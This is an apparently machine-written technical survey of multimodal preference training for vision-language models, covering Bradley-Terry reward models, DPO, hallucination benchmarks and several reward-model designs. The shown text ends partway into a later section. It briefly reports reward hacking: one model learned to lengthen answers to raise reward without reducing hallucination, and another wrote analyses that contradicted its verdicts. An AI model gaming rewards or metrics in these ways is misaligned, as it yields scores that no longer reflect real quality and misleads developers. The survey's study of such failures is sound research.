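# Multimodal feedback for aligning models to human preferences: does combining text and image signals improve context understanding?

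## What is multimodal feedback, and what could it improve?

Multimodal feedback is a way of training AI models on human judgements of their outputs when people judge more than one kind of material, such as text, images, audio or video. For example, a person looks at a picture, a question about it and two answers from a model, and marks the better answer. Developers then use thousands of these choices to train the model further. The term also covers judgements that people express in more than one form, for instance through a mark and a record of where they looked.

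Developers first used the method on text chatbots, then extended it to images, mainly to reduce hallucination, meaning statements in an answer that the image does not support. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces how its uses then spread to conversation, safety and reasoning. It is less clear whether such training makes a model better at understanding what a picture and a sentence mean together.

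The models discussed here are vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. In the classic design, an image encoder, a network trained on pictures, turns each patch of the photo into a list of numbers. A small projection layer converts those lists into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, with access to both the converted patches and the question. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call this late fusion and contrast it with newer designs that feed image features into a joint network or map pictures and words into one shared space from the start. The choice of design hardly affects the mathematics of feedback, because in every design the model assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$, given the image $I$ and the question $x$. Researchers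 write this probability as $\pi(y \mid I, x)$, and training changes it.

### A shop door at twenty to three

A user sends a model a photo of a shop door and asks, "Can I go in now?" A sign in the window reads "back at 3", and a clock behind the glass shows 2:40. The model's two candidate answers are "No, you'll have to wait" and "Yes, go ahead".

A person needs both the question and the photo to rank these answers. The answers are both fluent and polite, so someone who reads only the question cannot tell which is better. The right reply also depends on what the user wants to know, which the photo alone doesn't show.

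| Sign | Clock | Question | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| back at 3 | 2:40 | Can I go in now? | No |
| back at 3 | 3:10 | Can I go in now? | Yes, probably |
| back at 3 | 2:40 | Can I go in at half past three? | Yes, probably |
| back at 4 | 3:10 | Can I go in now? | No |

From here on, context understanding means giving the answer that the image and text together call for, and changing it when either changes in a way that matters. The second requirement is harder to meet, since a model that answers "no" to every question about shop doors gets the top row right without understanding the context. The example also requires knowledge that no object detector supplies, namely that "back at 3" implies an absent shopkeeper and a locked door, and that shopkeepers sometimes run late, which is why two of the answers should include "probably".

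### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training usually comes last. Yu and colleagues describe two earlier phases: pre-training on captioned images, which ties the encoder's output to language, and instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers to questions. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that the people or programs writing these reference answers have no information about what this particular model can make out in a picture. If a reference answer gives the time on a clock that the model cannot read, imitation teaches the model to guess. Feedback on the model's own answers can penalise the guess.

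Sun and his colleagues adapted RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to images, and say they were the first to do so successfully. They collected 10,000 human preferences for about $3,000. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two answers, and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If the answers tied, they chose the more helpful one.

Each judgement gives a preference pair: for one image and question, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. From these pairs the developers train a reward model, which maps an image, a question and an answer to a single number $r(I, x, y)$. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

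$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, x) = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the corresponding loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the crowdworkers chose "No, you'll have to wait". If the reward model scores that answer 2 points above its rival, the predicted probability of the vote is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the scores toward the opposite order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it.

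In the reinforcement learning step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(I,x),\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid I,x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being better. Sun and colleagues saw this with a plain reward model, when their system learned to write longer answers that scored higher without reducing hallucination.

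### DPO, which needs no reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal by a shorter route. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation for text, and for images one only has to add $I$ to the input. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(I,x,y)\Big)$$

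where $Z(I,x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

Both answers in a pair share an image and a question, so $Z$ cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains contains only the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

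In words: make the chosen answer more probable than it was at the start, relative to the rejected one.

The exact solution also suggests a limit on what feedback can do. It multiplies the old probabilities by a factor, so an answer that the old model would almost never give needs a very large reward to become likely. If the encoder cannot resolve the hands of the clock, votes on answers are an indirect way to fix the encoder.

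A more serious gap is that the loss does not force the probabilities to depend on the image, even though $I$ appears in every term. If most shops in the training photos are closed, the model can lower its loss by favouring "no" whatever the picture shows. This is a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording of answers that predicts the preferred answer without the image. The risk is real, since *PEA-DPO* (Wu, Wang and He, 2026) reports models that often fail to tell an image from a copy with critical visual context removed.

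One remedy turns the pair round. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a loss that holds the answer fixed and varies the image, with $I_w$ as the image that fits the answer and $I_l$ as one that does not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I_w,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I_l,x)}\right)\right]$$

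In the shop door example, this loss raises the probability of "No, you'll have to wait" when the clock shows 2:40 relative to its probability when the clock shows 3:10. The mathematics is looser than for ordinary DPO because $Z(I_w,x)$ and $Z(I_l,x)$ differ and so do not cancel, but the loss leaves them out anyway.

### Three meanings of the term

Writers use "multimodal feedback" for at least three things, and a claim about one of them need not hold for the others.

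"Multimodal feedback" often means only that the judged material is multimodal. The pairs above fit this definition because each contains a photo. Pairs whose outputs are images also fit. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which concerns inpainting (filling in missing parts of an image), $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two generated images.

A stricter use of the term requires the judge to see the image, as the crowdworkers did in 2023. But Yu and colleagues also list a method, PDS-DPO, in which a vision-language model writes answers about images and Llama-3-8B-ArmoRM, a reward model for text, scores them without access to the images. It could judge the two answers about the shop only by tone and plausibility. In an intermediate case, Sun and colleagues gave their improved reward model five human-written captions along with the picture, so that it could check an answer against a description. That helps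 only if a caption mentions the detail in dispute. A caption like "a shop with a glass door" wouldn't help it choose between the two answers about the shop.

The third usage concerns the form of the feedback. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit of information. In *RLHF-V*, people instead correct the hallucinated segments of an answer, so the training signal falls on the words that were wrong. Annotators can also label an answer clause by clause, as they did for the 16,000 examples in the M-HalDetect dataset. They could also point to the evidence, which a vote doesn't let them do, by writing "it's only 2:40, and the sign gives 3", drawing a box round the clock, or letting an eye tracker record their gaze while they decide.

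The three properties vary independently. For example, a worker may study the photo carefully but leave only a vote, and a judge without the photo can write a long, confident critique.

### What a claimed gain compares

When a paper reports that multimodal feedback improved a model, the meaning depends on the baseline.

The usual baseline is the same model before preference training. A developer needs this comparison to judge whether the training is worthwhile, but it can't show why the training worked, because preference training changes length, tone and caution along with anything visual. In the 2023 experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 before RLHF on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversational answers about images, and 1.8 out of 6 on the hallucination test MMHal-Bench. After ordinary RLHF with a larger reward model, the LLaVA-Bench score rose to 93.4, but the MMHal-Bench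 score stayed at 1.8. People who looked only at LLaVA-Bench would have reported a clear success. The version with captions reached 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench, but it also added penalties for wrong answers and for length, so the improvement can't be attributed to the captions alone.

Measuring what the images contribute requires a control with the same questions, answers and votes but no pictures. Suppose nine in ten shops in a training set are closed. A model trained with the photos may score 90% on a test with the same skew, but a model trained without them could also score 90% by always answering "closed". Researchers can remove the images at several points, and each tests something different. Hiding them from the people who vote shows how much of the preference could be read from the wording alone. Removing them from training shows whether they contributed to what the model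 learned, and removing them at test time shows whether the trained model relies on them.

Comparing results with and without images has limits. If the images make a difference, the model may still be relying on the wrong part of them. For example, it may have learned that unlit windows go with "no", which only a test that changes the clock and nothing else would expose. If the images make no difference, the dataset's pairs may not have required them. A drop at test time may also be partly due to the missing image being an unfamiliar input for a model that has always had one. Substituting a blank or unrelated picture is a sensible check.

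A different baseline is text preference data, which consists of pairs about purely textual tasks with no images. It tests whether image data justify the extra money and effort, since text comparisons are plentiful. There is some reason to consider this cheaper option. Yu and colleagues cite LMM-R1, a model that improved on mathematics problems with images after reinforcement learning on text-only mathematics, though this training differs from learning from people's preferences. If text preferences do as well as image preferences, the image data were not worth their price for that test. If image preferences do better, the images may still not be the reason. The two datasets differ in their questions, their answer styles and often their annotators, and practice on questions about photos could help a model on a test of such questions even with every photo deleted. Isolating the effect of the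 images therefore requires the image-removed control, the only one that keeps the text the same.

### What hallucination benchmarks measure

A baseline also needs a measure of performance. Of the 19 alignment datasets in the survey by Yu and colleagues, ten at least partly target hallucination, and most of the accompanying benchmarks measure it.

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined in two versions:

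$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

One example is a caption about a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. One of the caption's three objects, the bench, is not in the photo, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while a correct caption without the bench scored only 0.54, which shows why a separate measure was needed. Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions. In a common version, a language model extracts the objects from descriptions of 300 photos, and a program computes the share of object mentions that are false and the share of responses that contain a false mention.

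CHAIR uses a list of 80 everyday object types from the image collection MSCOCO. The list includes clocks, but not shop signs or the text on them. The answer "Yes, go ahead" sends the user to a locked door, but it cannot contain a hallucinated object because it mentions no objects.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests for a wider range of errors. It has 1,004 images with fuller annotations, and it includes yes/no questions about whether an object exists, about its state, number or action, and about whether two objects touch. For free descriptions, it reports both CHAIR and Cover, the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions. The two measures can favor different descriptions. If a photo has ten annotated objects, a description that names two of them correctly and no others has a CHAIR of 0 and a Cover of 20%, while one that names nine objects, eight of them correctly,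 has a CHAIR of 11% and a Cover of 80%. Many users would prefer the fuller description, but the benchmark's summary figure, the AMBER Score, averages $1 - \text{CHAIR}$ with the accuracy measure F1 on the yes/no questions and leaves out Cover.

Recent evidence suggests that methods for reducing hallucination can score better by making models say less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods on three models. On LLaVA-NeXT, the share of captions with a false object correlated at 0.73 with the share of real objects mentioned, so methods that produced fewer errors also tended to mention fewer real objects. The gains did not carry over to MMStar, a benchmark that excludes questions a model can answer from the text alone. Fine-grained perception improved by more than one percentage point in only two of the 18 combinations of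 method and model. A correlation over so few methods is rough, and two of the six did reduce hallucination on CHAIR without losing real objects. All six are also applied while a trained 7-billion-parameter model generates its answer, not through preference training, so the study leaves open whether feedback has the same effect. It is still a good reason to distrust any hallucination score reported without a measure of how many real objects the model mentions.

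MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built for their own experiment, comes closest to testing the shop door example. It has 96 open-ended questions about images in eight categories, including counting, spatial relations and comparison. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. Misread text and faulty inferences from visual detail fall under "other", which has only 12 questions, so a single answer changes that category's hallucination rate by more than eight percentage points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well, so "I can't tell whether the shop is open" might pass.

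The grader does not receive the image. In 2023 the available GPT-4 interface took only text, so the benchmark instead supplied a list of the image's contents and a human-written reference answer. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) still uses this text-only procedure, with a newer grader. The original grader agreed with people in 94% of cases when judging hallucinations by two early models, but a text-only grader can check an answer only as far as the reference goes. For example, Sun's team illustrated the benefits of RLHF with a photo of a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas. The reference answer places the photo at an airport in Houston, while the trained model named George Bush Intercontinental. Houston has two large airports, so the reference answer is not specific enough to confirm the model's.

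## How does a reward model combine an image and a text into one score?

The standard reward model is a vision-language model with a different last layer. The original last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next word. Developers replace it with a layer that outputs one number and then train on preference pairs. The reward model therefore starts with the original model's ability to process images and text.

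### From patches to a number

For the shop door, the input is the photo, the question "Can I go in now?" and one candidate answer, "No, you'll have to wait". The image encoder and projection layer convert the photo's patches into vectors $P(v_1), \dots, P(v_m)$. The language model receives these in one long sequence, followed by the word vectors $e(\cdot)$ of the question and then of the answer:

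$$P(v_1), \dots, P(v_m),\; e(x_1), \dots, e(x_n),\; e(y_1), \dots, e(y_k)$$

In each of its layers, every position updates its vector with a weighted mix of the vectors before it. This operation is called attention.

The new layer then takes the vector $h$ at the last position of the answer and computes $r(I,x,y) = w^\top h + b$, with learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$.

The last position is the natural place to take the score from because only it can draw on all the other positions, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning What Matters*. In the 7-billion-parameter model they use, $h$ has 3,584 components.

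The model computes a single score from vectors that can already combine image and text, rather than adding an image score to a text score. Long before the final layer, the vector for "wait" can combine information from the patches that show the clock and the sign with information from the word "now". Whether it does depends on the attention weights, and nothing in the design guarantees that the image patches will receive much weight.

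An example with two-component vectors shows the last step. Let $w = (0.7, -0.2)$ and $b = 0$. If "No, you'll have to wait" has $h = (2, 1)$, its score is $1.4 - 0.2 = 1.2$. If "Yes, go ahead" has $h = (1, 1.5)$, its score is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The scores differ by 0.8, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.69 that the first reply is preferred, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$.

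Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the zero point of these scores can differ from one input to the next. If an answer about the shop scores 1.2 and an answer about a holiday photo scores 0.9, a developer can't tell from those scores which answer is better.

The scoring layer is tiny. Chen and colleagues count about 3,600 added parameters in Skywork-VL, a popular 7-billion-parameter reward model, so nearly all of the judging happens in the underlying language model. In their own training, they update the language model and the scoring layers but freeze the image encoder and the projection layer, so training on preference votes cannot teach the encoder to capture visual details it misses.

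A slightly larger scoring layer may help. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several on VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the answer that people preferred on hallucination, reasoning and general questions about images. The model picked correctly in 71.2% of pairs with a single linear layer, and in 76.5% with two layers and a nonlinear function between them. Three, four and five layers gave 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. This uneven pattern looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of depth, so the best figure is probably partly due to chance.

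### The same ranking without the photo

Without the photo, the same reward model might score the answers 1.1 and 0.5 when given only the question and the answers, perhaps because cautious answers were preferred more often in its training data. The preference probability would then be 0.65 and the loss 0.44. The ranking is still correct, so a benchmark that counts correct rankings would give the model a point with or without the photo.

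The loss falls from 0.44 to 0.37, so it is slightly more informative than accuracy here. But the drop shows only that the photo changed the scores, not that the model used the time on the clock. If the scores are still 1.2 and 0.4 when the clock shows 3:10, the model did not use the time.

Li and colleagues produced a real case in which accuracy was equal but the rewards differed. They froze a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and trained only a linear scoring layer, which had 2,048 weights in the smallest version. This layer scored the average of the model's internal vectors for the answer. The training pairs needed no annotators. The chosen text was a caption from the web, and the rejected text was usually the same caption with one fact altered, such as the colour of a fence. With the largest model, the linear layer beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, provided it took its input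 from an intermediate layer of the model. In a test on a mid-sized version, the result was 5.8 points worse with the last layer.

They then divided the altered captions by whether CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, could detect the change, and trained one scoring layer on each part. The two layers had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. They also retrained the layer on a captioning model's own mistakes, which automatic checks had labelled. Caption hallucination fell 5.1 CHAIR points below that of the original captioning models, but the retrained layer scored lower on VL-RewardBench than the one it replaced.

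When the scoring layer was trained on chosen captions written by people and rejected captions written by a model, it scored only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of 5,000 human-labelled comparisons on which guessing gives 50%. This is probably because human and machine captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the layer learned all of these differences.

### Models that write before they choose

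Generative reward models write an analysis before picking the better answer, so they give reasons that a single score lacks. They also receive both answers together, whereas the models above score each answer separately.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL to do this. They prompt it to write a side-by-side analysis and then a single digit, 1 or 2, with no ties allowed. For the shop door, the model might mention the sign, read the clock, work out that twenty minutes remain, and end with 1.

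The training had two stages. The researchers gathered about 200,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o write an analysis for each one, with up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. Qwen2.5-VL first learned to imitate these analyses. Reinforcement learning then used only the hard pairs, on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed every time. In this stage the model writes its own analyses, and each one earns

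$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The first term checks the verdict against the preference label. The second uses another copy of Qwen2.5-VL to check that the verdict follows from the analysis, and the third checks the layout. If each term is 0 or 1, a correct verdict that fits its analysis earns 2, a correct verdict that contradicts its analysis earns 1.5, and a wrong verdict earns at most 0.5. The researchers added the consistency term because the model had begun to write analyses that favored answer 2 and then output 1. Rewarding only the verdict reinforced this mismatch whenever 1 was correct.

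No term in the score measures whether the analysis matches the picture. "The clock shows 2:55, so the shop is still closed" would earn the full 2 points, even though the clock in the picture shows 2:40.

To turn rewards into training steps, the algorithm first compares each reward with the rest of its batch, $A = (R - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the batch mean and $\sigma$ here stands for the standard deviation. It then maximises

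$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the $t$-th piece of text divided by its old probability. A positive $A$ makes the analysis more likely and a negative $A$ makes it less likely. The clipping is there to keep any one batch from changing the model too much, but it doesn't work when $A$ is negative and $\rho_t$ is large. In an example from the paper, a log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, so $\rho_t$ is nearly 20,000, and so is the loss if $A = -1$. The authors' version, StableReinforce, caps the ratio at 1,000 beforehand.

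A second fix deals with batches in which almost every verdict is correct. If 255 rewards are 1 and one is 0, the 0 gets an $A$ of about −16 and dominates the update, so StableReinforce ignores any $A$ more than three standard deviations from the mean. With the standard algorithm, Reinforce++, training collapsed and the model wrote garbled text.

R1-Reward got 71.9% of VL-RewardBench right, against 65.8% for IXC-2.5-Reward, which outputs a single score and was trained on more than a million pairs. Imitation alone reached 64.8%, so reinforcement learning added about seven points. On Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 82.2%, ten points above the best earlier model. On the strict measure of MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, which requires every pair in a group to be right, it scored 54.4%, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65.2%. Sampling fifteen analyses and taking the majority verdict raised all three results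 but took fifteen times the computation.

The evidence conflicts on whether writing before scoring helps a reward model. *R1-Reward* includes a single-score model with the same backbone and the same 200,000 pairs, which reached 56.4% on VL-RewardBench, while a model that writes a critique and then gives a score reached 60.8%. Averaged over the benchmark's three categories, the single-score model had 53.8% and R1-Reward had 71.4%. Four months later the same first author published *BaseReward*, in which a single-score model with that backbone and nominally the same data averaged 75.6%. These two versions of nearly the same baseline are 22 points apart, more than R1-Reward's original lead, so comparisons between designs depend heavily on how carefully researchers tuned the losing model.

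In the later comparison, R1-Reward beat the single-score model on safety and bias by 99.6% to 42.9%, and on coding by 79.6% to 49.3%. They nearly tied on visual question answering, at 86.5% and 84.3%. R1-Reward was seven points better on hallucination, while the single-score model was about fifteen points better on general questions about images. Much of the benefit of reasoning before choosing therefore comes in areas where the image is not the main difficulty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a single-score model would catch up if it had more training data on safety and coding.

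Producing a single score takes less compute than writing out an analysis. Chen and colleagues timed several 7-billion-parameter reward models on VL-RewardBench and found that UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasoning, needed 0.52 GPU-hours, while single-score models needed 0.22 to 0.27. The gap grows during training, when the reward model must judge many answers to each question. For example, eight answers need eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 written analyses.

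### Learned weights for 21 criteria

A single score also doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. For example, the answer "No, the sign says back at 5" gives the right advice but misreads the sign. VL-MDR, the reward model in *Learning What Matters*, divides the judgement into 21 dimensions, such as object location, counting, common-sense reasoning and harmful content, and learns how to recombine them.

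It uses two vectors from the language model: $h^q$ at the end of the question and $h^r$ at the end of the answer. Three small networks process them. From $h^q$, the first estimates which dimensions matter for this image and question, and the model keeps the top three ($m_k = 1$ for these, 0 for the rest). The second also uses $h^q$ and gives each dimension an importance $u_k$. From $h^r$, the third gives the answer a score $s_k$ on each dimension. The reward is

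$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{21} \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{m_k\, e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{u_j}}$$

Because the criteria depend only on the image and the question, both answers face the same ones.

Suppose the model picks three criteria for the shop door example: common-sense reasoning (weight 0.5), attributes of a single object (0.3) and scene (0.2). "No, you'll have to wait" gets $\sigma(s_k)$ values of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.73, so its reward is 0.81. "Yes, go ahead" gets the same values on the last two but only 0.27 on common sense, so its reward is 0.50. Training uses a margin loss instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the penalty disappears once the better answer leads by 0.3, as it does here. A developer can also see from the separate values which criterion made the difference, in this case common sense.

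Three large vision-language models labeled each dimension. Chen and colleagues started with about 414,000 existing preference pairs and kept the 321,000 on which all three models agreed with one another and with the original preference. This filter removes wrong labels, but it also removes pairs that are hard to judge.

In a controlled comparison on 200,000 pairs, a model that gives a single score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench, and the full VL-MDR method reached 70.8%. A version with 21 scores but no labels for which answer won on each dimension reached 68.7%, so two-thirds of the gain came without those labels. Training another model with DPO on pairs labeled by VL-MDR raised its MMHal-Bench score from 3.2 to 4.2, but pairs labeled with Skywork-VL's single scores produced the same 4.2. On this evidence, the dimensions are useful for diagnosis but don't give a better training signal.

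### A checklist for each picture

A fixed list of 21 dimensions has no entry for "knows that the shop reopens at 3". Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, instead have strong models write a separate checklist, or rubric, for every image and question. Each item has a criterion, a reference answer taken from the image, and a weight from 1 to 3. A vision-language model then gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item. It does this three times, and the median counts. The reward is the weighted sum

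$$r(I,x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

A rubric for the shop door could give 3 points for telling the user not to go in now, 2 for the reopening time and 1 for the length of the wait. "No, it reopens at 3, in about twenty minutes" earns 6, "No, you'll have to wait" earns 3, and "Yes, go ahead" earns 0.

The scores are used to build preference pairs for DPO. The preferred answer must satisfy the essential items, with at most one partial credit, and the rejected answer must clearly fail them. The gap between their totals must also exceed a threshold, which was 5 in the paper's ablation experiments. At that threshold, the long "No" would be paired with "Yes" for training, but the short "No" would not. Summing the checklist items gives more complete answers higher scores, though some users would prefer the short answer.

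Rubrics raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B as a judge from 71.7% to 74.8% over five preference benchmarks, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9%. Asking the same model to reason step by step lowered it to 69.2%. With rubrics, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on one of the five benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge. Some of the gain may come from the reference answers, which put facts from the image into words and so let the judge do part of its work by comparing two texts. For example, a judge that cannot read a clock in the image can still give the right score if a stronger model has read it correctly, but if the stronger model misread it, the error affects every score for that picture.

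The researchers sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-VL-30B on three tests of diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning, then built training pairs from them in two ways. Training on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered the model's average from 81.1% to 75.8%, while training on pairs selected by rubric raised it to 82.7%. Both versions had the same starting model and training recipe, so the choice of pairs probably caused the difference. On a broader in-house benchmark, the score rose only slightly, from 59.5 to 61.0, but the trained model also gave shorter answers. Instructing the original model to be concise had cut its score to 52.4.

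### A criterion in plain words

With rubrics, somebody other than the user still decides what matters. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds the criterion to the input as free text. The reward becomes $r(c, I, x, y)$, where $c$ might be "prefer the answer that tells me when to come back" or "prefer the shortest correct answer". These two criteria rank the two versions of "No" in opposite orders, even though the photo and the question are the same.

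Their benchmark covers nine tasks. In four, the model judges text written in response to text, an image, a video or a sound. In another four, it judges images, videos, sounds or 3D objects that other models generated from a text prompt. The ninth is image editing. Three doctoral students, working independently, wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They discarded 23% of the examples for unusable criteria and a further 15% because their preferences conflicted, which left 3,725.

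The team combined 248,000 ordinary preference pairs with 69,000 pairs that include a written criterion. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and three other models checked that each criterion supported its pair's label. The team then used this data to train a model that outputs one score, using the Bradley-Terry loss and keeping the image and audio encoders frozen. They trained a generative version on only 10,000 examples using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled verdicts on the same input.

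With ties allowed, the single-score model reached 65.4% on the benchmark, up from 46.7% for the model it started from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the general models, scored 66.5%, and the generative version scored 60.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the single-score model. Because it cannot declare a tie, the researchers counted small score gaps as ties and reported the result at the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy. Without ties, it scored 73.7%, compared with 76.7% for Claude.

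The written criteria clearly helped. A model trained only on the ordinary pairs scored 58.7% overall and 49.8% on questions about images, where the full version scored 60.2%.

The main results of these methods on the two most common benchmarks are as follows, in per cent.

| Reward model | What it produces | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (prompted) | written comparison | 65.8 | 70.8 |
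| R1-Reward | analysis, then a choice | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| VL-MDR | weighted sum of three scores | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B with rubrics | weighted checklist | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| Omni-Reward, single score | one score | 76.3 | 70.5 |

The models' ranking depends on the benchmark, and the models differ in backbone and training data as well as in design. The low results in the last column are partly due to coding questions, of which VL-MDR got 45.2% right and Omni-Reward 48.5%, both below chance. Omni-Reward's lead on VL-RewardBench comes mainly from its hallucination score of 94.2%, while its reasoning score is only 60.4%. Its strength on hallucination is unsurprising, because more than 80,000 of its training pairs came from RLAIF-V, a dataset that targets hallucination.

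### When the outputs are images

For image generation, the text is the request and the two candidates are pictures. A user might ask for "a shop door with a sign reading 'back at 3' and a clock showing 2:40" and get one picture with the right time and one with a third hand on the clock. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same, except that the text $T$ is now fixed and the image varies:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(T, I_w) - f(T, I_l)\big)\big]$$

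*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early general model of this kind. The model extracts features from the image and the prompt with BLIP, an older image-text model, joins them through attention, and passes the result to a small network that outputs the score. Annotators ranked four to nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs. ImageReward matched human preferences on 65.1% of the test pairs, and CLIP on 54.8%. An aesthetic score that rates pictures without reading the prompt got 57.4%, so it beat CLIP, which compares the prompt with the picture. This is the reverse of a text-only shortcut, which ignores the picture. Two annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so ImageReward's result is close to the rate of agreement between people.

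Since 2025, developers have trained single models to judge both text about images and images made from text. UnifiedReward was an early example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), it was trained with supervised learning, and its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, with GRPO. The same survey describes AlphaGRPO, a counterpart to rubrics that breaks the request into small questions and checks the finished picture against each. For the shop door, these might be "Is there a clock?" and "Does it show 2:40?"

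The unified models do not yet outperform specialized ones on every task. On the image-generation part of the Omni-Reward benchmark, without ties, UnifiedReward got 68.9% and Omni-Reward's single-score model got 67.1%, while HPSv2, a CLIP-based scorer from 2023 that handles only generated images, got 73.7%. Part of that test comes from the collection HPSv2 was trained on, but Omni-Reward's model was also trained on 50,000 pairs from that collection and still scored lower. On text about images, Omni-Reward's model got 72.8% and HPSv2 got 55.1%, barely better than guessing.

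Jin and colleagues also tested whether learning one kind of judgement helps with the other. With ties allowed, their starting model scored 51.9% on text about images and 47.4% on generated images. Training only on text about images raised the score on that task to 59.6% but lowered the score on generated images to 41.5%. Training only on generated images and videos raised the score on generated images to 58.9% but lowered the score on text about images to 45.8%. The model trained on everything scored 60.2% on text about images and 58.4% on generated images, about as good as each specialist at its own task. This single experiment with one starting model provides no evidence that judging whether a picture fits a text and judging whether a text fits a picture are the same skill.

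## How much do models improve when people compare their answers about images?

Since 2023, comparisons of models before and after preference training have shown clear gains in open conversation, far fewer unsafe answers, and small or mixed changes on questions with one correct answer.

### The first experiment, in 2023

Sun and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same instruction-tuned model and trained a single reward model on the judgements about hallucination and about helpfulness.

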